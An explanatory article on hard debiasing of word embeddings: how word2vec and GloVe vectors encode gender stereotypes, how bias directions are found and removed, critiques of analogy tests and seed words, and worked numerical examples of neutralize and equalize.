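# Hard debiasing of word embeddings and its effect on text and dialogue generation

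## Word vectors, gender associations and text generators

Hard debiasing is a procedure for removing gender stereotypes from a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers called its vector. Computer programs use these vectors as a rough substitute for knowledge of what words mean. The numbers are based on which words appear near each other in large collections of text, so they reflect the text's stereotypes as well as its facts. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced the procedure in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* It finds the direction along which the vectors of words such as "she" and "he" differ, removes that direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, and puts the two words of each gendered pair at equal distances from every neutral word. Researchers have since applied related methods to programs that generate text,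 especially dialogue models, which produce the next reply in a conversation.

Gender associations in word embeddings first raised concern because they could affect applications such as web search. For example, a search engine might use an embedding to judge the relevance of near-identical web pages by two computer science students, John and Mary. If computer science terms lie closer to male names than to female ones, the engine would rank John's page higher. This example is hypothetical, but by 2016 embeddings were already used in document ranking and sentiment analysis.

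### From text to vectors

Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty sauces" will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear near the same words.

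The software package word2vec makes a prediction exercise out of that guess. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described the variant known as skip-gram with negative sampling. The program starts by giving every word a random vector and then runs through the text. When it reaches "apricot" in a phrase about a tablespoon of apricot jam, it treats the words in a small window around "apricot" as true neighbours and draws a few random words, "aardvark" for instance, as false ones. For a centre word w and a candidate neighbour c it computes

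P(c is a true neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w)),

where c·w is the inner product of the two vectors (defined below). It then shifts the numbers slightly, so that the probability rises for "jam" and falls for "aardvark". Over billions of words these small shifts add up to an embedding. Each word in fact has two vectors, one as a centre word and one as a neighbour; users keep the first or add the two together.

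Two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing side by side, as long as they appear near similar words. This explains why, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male" even though "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". Writers presumably leave out the gender they expect, so counting how often the words appear together would give the wrong association.

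GloVe, the other embedding method that matters here, starts from a complete table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that the informative quantity is a ratio. In their corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable, while "water" and "fashion" both had ratios close to one. They therefore fitted the vectors so that the inner product of word i with context word k, plus a constant for each of the two words, approximates the logarithm of how often they occur together. Subtracting the equation for one word from the equation for another gives, approximately,

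(w_i − w_j)·c_k = log( P(k near i) / P(k near j) ).

If i and j are "she" and "he", the difference between their vectors summarizes which context words appear more often around one pronoun than around the other. Some of those differences come from definitions and others from stereotypes, and the subtraction mixes them.

### Length, cosine and projection

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The arrow (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both numbers by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length one. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, so (2, 1)·(0.6, 0.8) = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

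Long vectors tend to have large inner products, which makes the raw figure a poor measure of similarity. The cosine corrects for this by dividing by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v).

The cosine runs from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for opposite arrows. In the example it is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

The projection of a vector on a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. If g is a direction of length one, the projection of w on g is (w·g)g. With w = (2, 1) and g = (0.6, 0.8), that is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from w leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with g is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along g remains. The core operation of hard debiasing is this same subtraction, applied to vectors of 300 numbers instead of two. Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale every word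 vector to length one, so w·g is also the cosine between the word and the direction. Researchers often call the number w·g the word's projection.

### Stereotypes in the Google News vectors

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" focuses on a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. The embedding represents each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers, and the paper uses 26,377 common lower-case entries. It subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then projects the names of occupations onto it. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser were at the "she" end, while maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect were at the "he" end. The comparison excluded words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates gender.

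To test whether this ordering matches what people regard as stereotypes, the researchers had ten US crowd workers rate each occupation as female-stereotyped, male-stereotyped or neutral. The projections and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The paper calls this correlation strong, though "moderate" seems more accurate. The same occupations came out in much the same order when projected in a GloVe embedding of web text, with a correlation of 0.81, so the ordering is not an accident of one corpus.

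Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The same arithmetic applied to "computer programmer" gives "homemaker", the finding that made the paper famous. Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for analogies systematically, scoring pairs of words x and y by the cosine between x − y and she − he. They admitted only pairs whose vectors lay within a distance of 1 of each other. They then showed 150 pairs to crowd workers. At least half of the raters judged 72 of these pairs to be appropriate to gender (queen and king, for example) and 29 to reflect a stereotype (sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon).

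Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected that the search cannot return a neutral answer. Standard analogy code excludes the three input words from the results, a rule Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. The rule does little harm when the right answer is a new word, as with "queen". But in "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the unbiased answer is presumably "doctor", which the code excludes. When Nissim and colleagues removed the rule, the search returned "doctor", and for the famous "man is to computer programmer" query it returned "computer programmer". In Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a software library that measures bias, "volleyball" minus "she" plus "he" likewise yields "volleyball", and yields "football" only when the code excludes the inputs.

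Without the ban, the search also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies drops from 0.74 to 0.21, because the starting word dominates the sum. The answers "doctor" and "nurse" are therefore both weak evidence about whether the vectors are biased.

The systematic search has a similar flaw because a pair that repeats one word has no difference vector and scores zero. Its results also depend on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to x", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original distance limit and the 50,000 most frequent words, "doctors" with a tighter limit, and "gynecologist" with a vocabulary of 100,000. Researchers' expectations also play a part. Nissim and colleagues describe another group that reversed its query by mistake and still found an answer among the top results that fitted the stereotype it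 was looking for.

Individual analogies, including the one in the paper's title, therefore measure very little. The count of 29 stereotyped pairs out of 150 is not a rate of bias, because the method could not propose a neutral pair. This problem does not affect the occupation lists or their correlation with crowd ratings, since neither involves a search that excludes words. Nissim and colleagues still hold that embeddings encode human biases, and that other methods show this better.

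### Measuring the associations

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of association. Direct bias links a neutral word to explicitly gendered ones. Let N be a set of words that should be neutral and g the gender direction, which they compute from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". Then

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over every w in N.

The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts as 1; at c = 1, the formula is the plain average of the absolute cosines. For 327 occupations and c = 1 they obtained 0.08, and Responsibly's result on the Google News vectors was 0.073. They take their figure to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. An average doesn't quite establish that, because many small leanings can produce the same average as a few large ones. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have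 an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, and 0.08 is less than twice that, though the comparison is rough because word vectors are not spread as evenly as random directions.

Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from a gender stereotype. For example, "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" lie much closer to "softball" than to "football", while "businessman" and "maestro" lie at the football end of the same line. Two words can also lean toward the same gender without a stereotype being the reason they are similar. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be similar in any case. It is difficult to separate similarity due to stereotype from similarity due to meaning. Deleting "she" and "he" from the table of word vectors would not remove indirect bias, because the other vectors would stay the same and "receptionist" would still be close to "softball".

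The most widely used test of such associations comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and faster responses to a pairing indicate a closer mental link. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

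s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

d = ( mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ) / ( standard deviation of s over X and Y together ).

The p-value comes from reshuffling the target words into two new sets of equal size and counting how often the difference between them exceeds the original difference. With eight male and eight female first names as targets, and words for career and family as attributes, GloVe vectors gave an effect size of 1.81 out of a possible 2, with p below 0.001. Because the effect size is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, a high value means that the two sets of names hardly overlap, though the associations themselves may still be small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

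In the same paper, a companion test compared the vectors for 50 occupations with US labour statistics for 2015. The more strongly an occupation's vector was associated with female words, the larger the share of women in that job tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90. Much of the "bias" that these measures detect is therefore an accurate record of who does which work. Whether a program should use that record depends on the task, so Bolukbasi and colleagues define neutral words relative to an application.

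### How a dialogue model produces a reply

A dialogue model takes the conversation so far as input and builds its reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It first looks up a vector for each input word in an embedding table. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The vector that the network computes at a position is called a hidden state and, unlike the entry in the table, depends on the surrounding words. In Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, the looked-up vectors serve as the first hidden states and each layer refines them. At the end the model takes the inner product of the last hidden state h with an output vector u for every word in the vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities:

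P(next word is v) = exp(h·u_v) / Σ exp(h·u_k), summed over every word k in the vocabulary.

A text generator draws the next word from a probability distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how a stereotype can enter with a model trained on many sentences in which a professor is "he". The model may learn to give male pronouns a high probability after "professor".

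Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50 words at every step would score 50. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of the training text with group words swapped, such as "he" for "she", before training.

Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The money and river senses of "bank" share one vector, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, whereas current models compute a separate vector for each use. Static embeddings are still used. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors on recent text, partly because the 2014 set had no entry for "covid". They recommend such vectors for languages with little data, for settings with limited computing power and for work on interpretability.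 *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact static encoder for Russian sentences, argues for using static encoders on hardware with little memory or no graphics processor. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) used static vectors because shuffling the words of a text then changes only their order.

Chat models learn their own input vectors while learning to predict words, instead of using these downloaded tables. Editing the Google News embedding therefore does not affect them, and hard debiasing a chat model requires changing vectors inside the model.

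## Finding the bias subspace

Hard debiasing begins by using a short list of word pairs to find a direction. One pair, such as "she" and "he", would be enough in principle, but Bolukbasi and colleagues pool ten. Their algorithm can also keep several directions, which together form the bias subspace. The later steps remove only what lies inside this subspace, so a poor estimate limits how much bias they can remove.

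### From word pairs to a direction

The algorithm takes a list of defining sets D₁, …, Dₙ and a number k of directions to keep. Each defining set contains words that differ mainly in gender, such as {she, he} or {mother, father}. For each set the algorithm computes the mean vector

μ_i = (1/|D_i|) × Σ w, summed over every w in D_i,

and subtracts it from each word in the set. "Mother" and "father" both concern parents, and the subtraction takes that shared part away. The algorithm then combines the remainders in a covariance matrix with 300 rows and 300 columns:

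C = Σ_i (1/|D_i|) × Σ (w − μ_i)(w − μ_i)ᵀ, with the inner sum over every w in D_i.

Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the spread in the remainders each accounts for. The top k directions form the bias subspace B.

The calculation is simpler with pairs. If d is the difference between the two words of a pair, their remainders are d/2 and −d/2, and C is a quarter of the sum of the products d dᵀ. The top direction g is the unit vector that maximizes Σ (g·d_i)². Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The sum of their products has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so g is (1, 0) and accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variance. What the pairs have in common adds up along g, while their individual deviations are left in the second direction. Because the formula squares each term, swapping the words of a pair changes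 nothing. The sign of g is therefore arbitrary, and the user has to check which end is female.

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, proved that this step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each pair has to be centred on its own mean, because centring the difference vectors across pairs would subtract their average, which is roughly the gender direction. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, stack the differences and take the top singular vector without centring, which for pairs gives the same direction. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) still uses the original method, centring each pair and taking the top component as its gender axis.

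A single pair of gendered words is not enough to find the gender direction reliably, because the differences between pairs are not parallel. For example, "grandmother" minus "grandfather" does not equal "gal" minus "guy". One reason is that some words have other meanings. "Man" can also mean people in general, an exclamation or a verb ("man the station"), and "grandfather" is a verb in regulations. Some pairs also carry their own associations. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and this gap is larger than for other pairs. Word counts in any finite text also vary randomly. Combining several pairs reduces these effects, provided that the pairs don't share the same fault.

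Bolukbasi and colleagues checked each of their ten pairs against human judgement. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often. They classified a word as female if its vector lay closer to the female member of the pair. With she–he, they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Because the pair separates "sewing" from "football" about as well as it separates "waitress" from "menswear", it does not distinguish stereotypical words from definitional ones. Hard debiasing needs a separate list of neutral words for that.

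### How many directions to keep

To choose k, Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled each of the ten pair differences to length one and computed their principal components. The first component accounted for most of the variance. Even ten random vectors produce components of unequal size, so the researchers repeated the analysis with ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and averaged over 1,000 draws. Such vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so each component gets roughly a tenth of the variance, and the decline from first to last is gentle. The steep drop after the first component in the real data therefore reflects something the pairs share, and the researchers set k to 1.

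*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) later found that the difference vectors of the same ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. This fits the result above, because ten unit vectors with that average cosine must have a top component that accounts for at least half of their variance. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the pairs still differ considerably in direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component accounts for about 48% of the variance in their own set of pairs.

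These percentages describe the differences between paired words, not how much of the gender information in the other 26,000 words lies along g. Dev and Phillips came closer to measuring this with a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. They projected the whole vocabulary onto the ten-dimensional space spanned by their pair differences and found that the first singular value was almost twice the second, and that the rest declined slowly. The first value still stood out, though less, when they replaced one word of each pair with a random word (chair–woman, for example), but not when they used pairs of random words or random vectors. They concluded that there is roughly one important gender direction and that the remaining directions resemble random ones.

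The chair–woman result shows that a dominant component need not represent gender, because those pairs do not contrast two genders. A dominant component shows that the differences between paired words have something in common, and a researcher has to look at the words along it to find out what. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested whether the pairing matters by shuffling gender pairs so that female words were no longer matched with their male counterparts. They trained 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on 8,888 New York Times articles from the spring of 2016 and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of the text. With the original pairs, one component dominated. Its female end included "herself", "she" and "pregnant", and its male end included "his", "himself" and "baseball". After shuffling, no single component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared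 at the same end of one component. That component presumably reflected kinship, which cancels out when the words are paired correctly.

The same test gave the opposite result for social class, where the first component explained more variance for shuffled pairs than for correct pairs such as richest–poorest. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction captures the intended concept. For gender, the evidence for k = 1 is reasonably good because the variance, the shuffling test and the words along the direction all support it.

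### Sensitivity to the chosen words

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the measured bias depends on the choice of word pair. They projected 320 occupations in the Google News embedding onto the difference vector of each of the ten pairs and recorded whether each score was male or female. The pairs had a kappa coefficient of 0.45, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten pairs. In one variant of the measure, "surgeon" leaned male on she–he and female on woman–man.

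Some of these reversals are harmless, since a score near zero changes sign easily. But the sizes of the scores were also unstable. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair with its capitalized form and tested whether the pair could predict the gender of traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists "assertive" as masculine and "compassionate" as feminine. The table shows their kappas next to the accuracies from 2016.

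| Pair | Accuracy, definitional words | Accuracy, stereotypical words | Kappa with capitalized pair | Kappa with Bem traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 84% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
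| gal–guy | 85% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| female–male | 84% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.01 |

No pair is best throughout. Daughter–son has the highest accuracies on the crowd's words but is close to chance on the Bem traits. She–he does well in every column, which supports Zhang and colleagues' advice to prefer neutral pairs that are clear opposites. Their experiments used one pair at a time, so the results support pooling pairs as much as they count against the method. They don't show how far the pooled direction would move if someone chose a different set of ten pairs.

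Researchers seldom examine their choice of word pairs. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of such "seed" words from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and found that seven of the papers had taken seeds from earlier bias research. Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists were among the most popular sources, although they do not explain in their paper why they used their ten pairs. Seeds that suit news text may be rare or have other meanings in a different corpus, and the frequency of the seeds can distort the result. Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers compare several seed sets and publish their reasons for the final choice.

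First names are an obvious alternative to pronouns and family words. Dev and Phillips took ten common male and ten common female names. Names have no natural opposites, so instead of pairing them they subtracted one average from the other:

g_names = (s − m) / (length of s − m),

where s is the mean vector of the female names and m that of the male names. The cosine between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees. The two are clearly related, but about a third of the squared length of either lies outside the other.

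Dev and Phillips projected each direction out of every word vector, including those of gendered words, which is simpler than hard debiasing. They ranked occupations by closeness to the average male word and again by closeness to the average female word, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the occupations are in the same order for both genders. Removing the word-pair direction gave 0.996 when the test used word pairs and 0.935 when it used names. Removing the name direction gave 0.943 with word pairs and 0.999 with names. Each direction did best on the words that had defined it, so a test that reuses those words will overstate how well the debiasing worked.

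Names also carry information about age and ethnicity. Dev and Phillips used this to find other directions, for example by subtracting the average of European-American names from the average of Hispanic ones. "Latino", "hispanic", "drugs" and "illegal" were all close to the resulting direction. But if the female names used to find a gender direction belong to an older generation than the male names, the direction will partly encode age. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns gave different subspaces, some of which tracked age instead of gender.

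An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, reduce the manual work with an algorithm that starts from a single pair, such as she–he. It ranks all other words by how much closer their dictionary definitions are to the definition of "she" than to that of "he", keeps about 30 words for each side, and subtracts one side's average vector from the other's. They built it for a method that reduces bias during training, but it could also supply a direction for hard debiasing. The choice of starting pair still matters, as with race, where they began with "black" and "white", which are also colours.

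### More than two groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their formulas for sets of any size but tested them only on pairs. For race, they projected occupations onto the difference between "minorities" and "whites", which put "lawyer" and "legislator" near one end and "butler" and "footballer" near the other. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the subspace step to three racial and three religious groups, using word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences written by US Reddit users. Each defining set has one word per group, such as {jew, christian, muslim}. The algorithm subtracts the set's mean from each word's vector, pools the remainders from all sets and keeps the top k principal components. The value of k is chosen by inspecting the eigenvalues, which measure the variance along each component, or by using a threshold.

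One direction is rarely enough for three groups, because on a line one group has to lie between the other two, even if nothing about the groups justifies that order. The remainders of a three-word set span up to two dimensions, so k = 2 is the natural starting point. Manzini and colleagues' results for religion fit this reasoning. For subspaces of different sizes, they measured the correlation between an occupation's original association with a group and how many of its 100 nearest neighbours shared that association. For "muslim", the correlation fell from 0.858 in the original embedding to 0.774 with one direction, 0.715 with two and 0.712 with three. For "jew", it rose slightly from 0.767 to 0.795 with one direction, then fell to 0.718 with two. A third direction did not clearly lower the correlation for any group, and the correlations remained high throughout.

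The extension assumes that a linear boundary can separate each group from all the others. Manzini and colleagues accept a "loss of resolution" in order to handle several groups. For gender, a word's position on g shows which gender it leans toward and how far. In a subspace for several groups, the length of a word's projection still measures how much of its vector lies in the subspace, but neither end of an axis corresponds to a single group. The method also assumes that the words in a set are equivalent apart from the group they name. That is harder to achieve for race than for pronouns, and Manzini and colleagues' lists come from studies of stereotypes in the United States. Surnames don't solve the problem either. Antoniak and Mimno found published lists of "Black" and "White" surnames that both contained Harris and Robinson, and the resulting direction hardly separated the two lists.

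Another approach builds the subspace from psychology's stereotype content model, which describes prejudice along two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* (2026) uses 15 word pairs for each dimension, such as genuine–fake, and keeps one principal component for each. The same two-dimensional subspace works for any group, including combinations such as race with gender, so each group doesn't need its own defining set. However, it can only capture prejudice about warmth or competence.

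Gender has more than two categories, and a direction from she to he leaves non-binary people out. A word's projection on this direction is a single number on a scale between female and male. A word for a non-binary identity may score near zero, as may "table", even though "table" has nothing to do with gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), which surveyed non-binary people familiar with AI, describes how language models can contribute to a cycle in which non-binary identities are erased. The formula could easily include a third word in each defining set, but a third category would treat many non-binary genders as one, and words for them may be too rare or ambiguous to have reliable vectors. "They", for instance, is usually plural. Antoniak and Mimno acknowledge that a binary can be a deliberate simplification that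 makes some bias measurable, and ask researchers to document it as such.

### Testing for a curved subspace

All these variants assume that group information lies in a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane. Vargas and Cotterell call this the linear subspace hypothesis and point out that there is no prior reason to expect something as complex as gender bias to be linear. If gender followed a curve through the embedding space, subtracting the projection onto a straight line would not remove all of it.

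They tested the hypothesis with kernel PCA. It maps each vector to a longer one and looks for a linear subspace there, which can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. For example, (a, b) can become (a², √2ab, b²). The inner product of two such longer vectors equals the squared inner product of the originals, so a program can compute it without writing the longer vectors out. A function that supplies such inner products directly is a kernel, κ. After removal of the bias subspace, the similarity of words z and w is

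κ(z, w) − Σ β_j(z) β_j(w), summed over the k directions,

where β_j(w) is the coordinate of w on direction j in the larger space. If κ is the ordinary inner product, this is the linear projection of the 2016 method, without the rescaling to length one. Vargas and Cotterell neutralized every word in this way and left out the equalize step.

The non-linear versions did no better overall. On the WEAT comparison of career and family words, the effect size in the Google News embedding was 1.62 before removal, 1.33 after linear removal and between 1.31 and 1.32 with three non-linear kernels. A classifier trained to distinguish words that had originally leaned female from words that had leaned male fell from 97.4% accuracy to 70.2% after linear removal and to about 72% after non-linear removal. In GloVe vectors, its accuracy was 75.7% after linear removal, within half a point of that with two of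 the kernels, and 91.4% with the third. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity hardly changed under any version.

Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but their results support only the narrower claim that the curved surfaces they tested capture no more gender bias than a flat one. A classifier that is right 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, still finds gender information, so the linear subspace did not contain all of it. The linear and non-linear versions also learn from the same few defining pairs, and a more flexible surface can't recover associations that those pairs don't exhibit. They limit the finding to the kernels they tried and allow that another non-linear method might work better.

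## Removing the subspace from the vectors

Once it has the bias subspace, hard debiasing edits two groups of words. It neutralizes words that should have nothing to do with gender, such as "nurse", and equalizes pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as "she" and "he". A gendered word that belongs to no listed pair, such as "actress", keeps its old vector. Both steps start from the word's projection on the subspace B,

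w_B = Σ (w·b_j) b_j, summed over the k directions b_j of B.

For a single gender direction g, this is just (w·g)g.

### Neutralize and equalize

To neutralize a word, the algorithm subtracts the projection and rescales what is left to length one:

w_new = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The word vectors had length one to begin with, so with a single direction the rescaling stretches the remainder by a factor of 1/√(1 − (w·g)²). For a projection of 0.08, the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations, the factor is about 1.003, and the new vector has a cosine of 0.997 with the old one. Neutralizing an ordinary occupation word hardly moves it.

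Equalizing works on a set E of words, usually a pair. Let μ be the mean of their vectors and ν = μ − μ_B the part of that mean outside the subspace. Each word w in E becomes

w_new = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|.

All words in the set now share the same part ν outside the subspace. For a pair of words and a single direction g, the fraction equals g for one word and −g for the other, so the two words become ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g. The square root keeps each vector's length at one because ν is perpendicular to g, which makes the squared length |ν|² + (1 − |ν|²) = 1.

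Subtracting μ_B centres the pair before the scaling. This matters for pairs such as "male" and "female", which both lie on the female side of zero in the Google News embedding, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that "male" is there because of phrases such as "male nurse". Suppose the projections are 0.1 and 0.5. Without centring, the algorithm would scale both to the same positive value, and the words would end up with identical vectors because they already share ν. Subtracting the mean of 0.3 first gives −0.2 and 0.2, which the algorithm then scales to equal and opposite values.

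Equalizing also deletes every difference between the two words outside the subspace. The average of two unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either, so a badly matched pair has a short ν, and the part along g must be larger to bring the length back to one. One pair that WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, the guide to a software library for measuring and reducing bias, takes from the 2016 project is "fella" and "granny", which differ in age as well as gender. Equalizing them removes the difference in age and puts them further apart along g than a closely matched pair.

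### Why neutral words end up at equal distances

The guarantee behind hard debiasing takes only a few lines to prove. Let w be a neutralized word and e₁ and e₂ two words from the same equalized set. Since e₁ and e₂ both contain the same ν, their difference e₁ − e₂ lies entirely inside B. Nothing of w lies inside B, so

w·(e₁ − e₂) = 0, and therefore w·e₁ = w·e₂.

For vectors of length one, |w − e|² = 2 − 2 w·e, so the distances are equal too. The proof works for any number of directions and for sets of any size.

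A made-up embedding with three dimensions shows both steps at work. Let g be (1, 0, 0).

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | (0, 0.730, 0.684) |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.714, 0.7, 0) |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.714, 0.7, 0) |

Subtracting the projection from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.64, 0.60), which has length 0.877, and dividing by that length gives the vector in the table. The mean of the two pronouns is (0.1, 0.7, 0), so ν is (0, 0.7, 0) and the square root is √(1 − 0.49), or 0.714. Before the edit, "nurse" had an inner product of 0.768 with "she" and 0.224 with "he". Afterwards, both inner products were 0.511.

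Equalizing is also needed to make "nurse" equally similar to "she" and "he". After neutralizing alone, "nurse" has an inner product of 0.438 with the original "she" and 0.584 with the original "he", so it would have gone from being more similar to "she" to being more similar to "he". This happens because the two pronouns also differ in the second dimension, a difference that equalizing removes.

The guarantee covers the similarity between a neutral word and the words in an equalized pair, but not the similarity between two neutral words. In the example, the inner product of "nurse" and "receptionist" rises from 0.986 to 0.994. Both words leaned female, "receptionist" more than "nurse", and the edit removed that difference.

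Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved something more ambitious: under certain conditions, projecting out the subspace gives the same vectors as training on an unbiased text. Word2vec and GloVe both approximate a table M of how strongly words occur together, in which the entry for word w and neighbour x is the inner product of w with x's neighbour vector. Call w unbiased for the pair (x, y) if its entries for x and y are equal. If the neighbour vectors are a constant multiple a of the word vectors, then

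M(w, x) − M(w, y) = a w·(x − y),

and this is zero once the algorithm has projected x − y out of w.

The 2016 procedure does not meet these conditions. The vectors must reproduce M exactly, but 300 numbers per word can only approximate it. The subspace must contain the difference vector of every pair, but Bolukbasi and colleagues keep only the top component of ten. The vectors also must not be rescaled before the subspace is removed, because M depends on their lengths. Even if all three conditions hold, the result applies only to the chosen pairs. A word that is unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman".

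### Choosing which words to edit

Few words are gendered by definition, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed those and treated all others as neutral. They searched WordNet, an electronic dictionary, for definitions that contain words such as "female", "wife" or "brother". The search returned several hundred of the 26,377 words in their filtered embedding. They reviewed these by hand and kept 218, dropping words such as "mating", whose definition mentions both sexes although the word applies to neither in particular.

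They had web search in mind and counted doubtful words as neutral. For example, WordNet defines "vest" as a man's undergarment, but people of any gender can wear one, so "vest" is not on the gender-specific list. "Beard" is on the list even though some women have beards. They call the choice of words partly subjective and recommend adapting it to the application. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not in the sense of breastfeeding, and a static embedding has one vector for both senses.

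To cover all three million entries of the Google News embedding, they trained a linear classifier to separate the 218 gendered words from the rest and applied it to the entries they had filtered out. This extended the list to 6,449 entries. The classifier's accuracy was well over 99%, but labelling every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time. Its F-score, which combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of gendered words it finds, was 0.627 out of 1. The list that WEFE prints therefore includes entries that are not gendered, such as "chocolate_eclair", "summa_cum" and "wolf_cub".

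These oddities are rare phrases, so exempting them does little harm. Exempting common words matters more, and the 218 include "housewife", "maid", "diva", "hostess", "handyman" and "obstetrics", which keep whatever gender component they had. The list in WEFE's guide also exempts "socialite", one of the occupations at the far "she" end of the original embedding.

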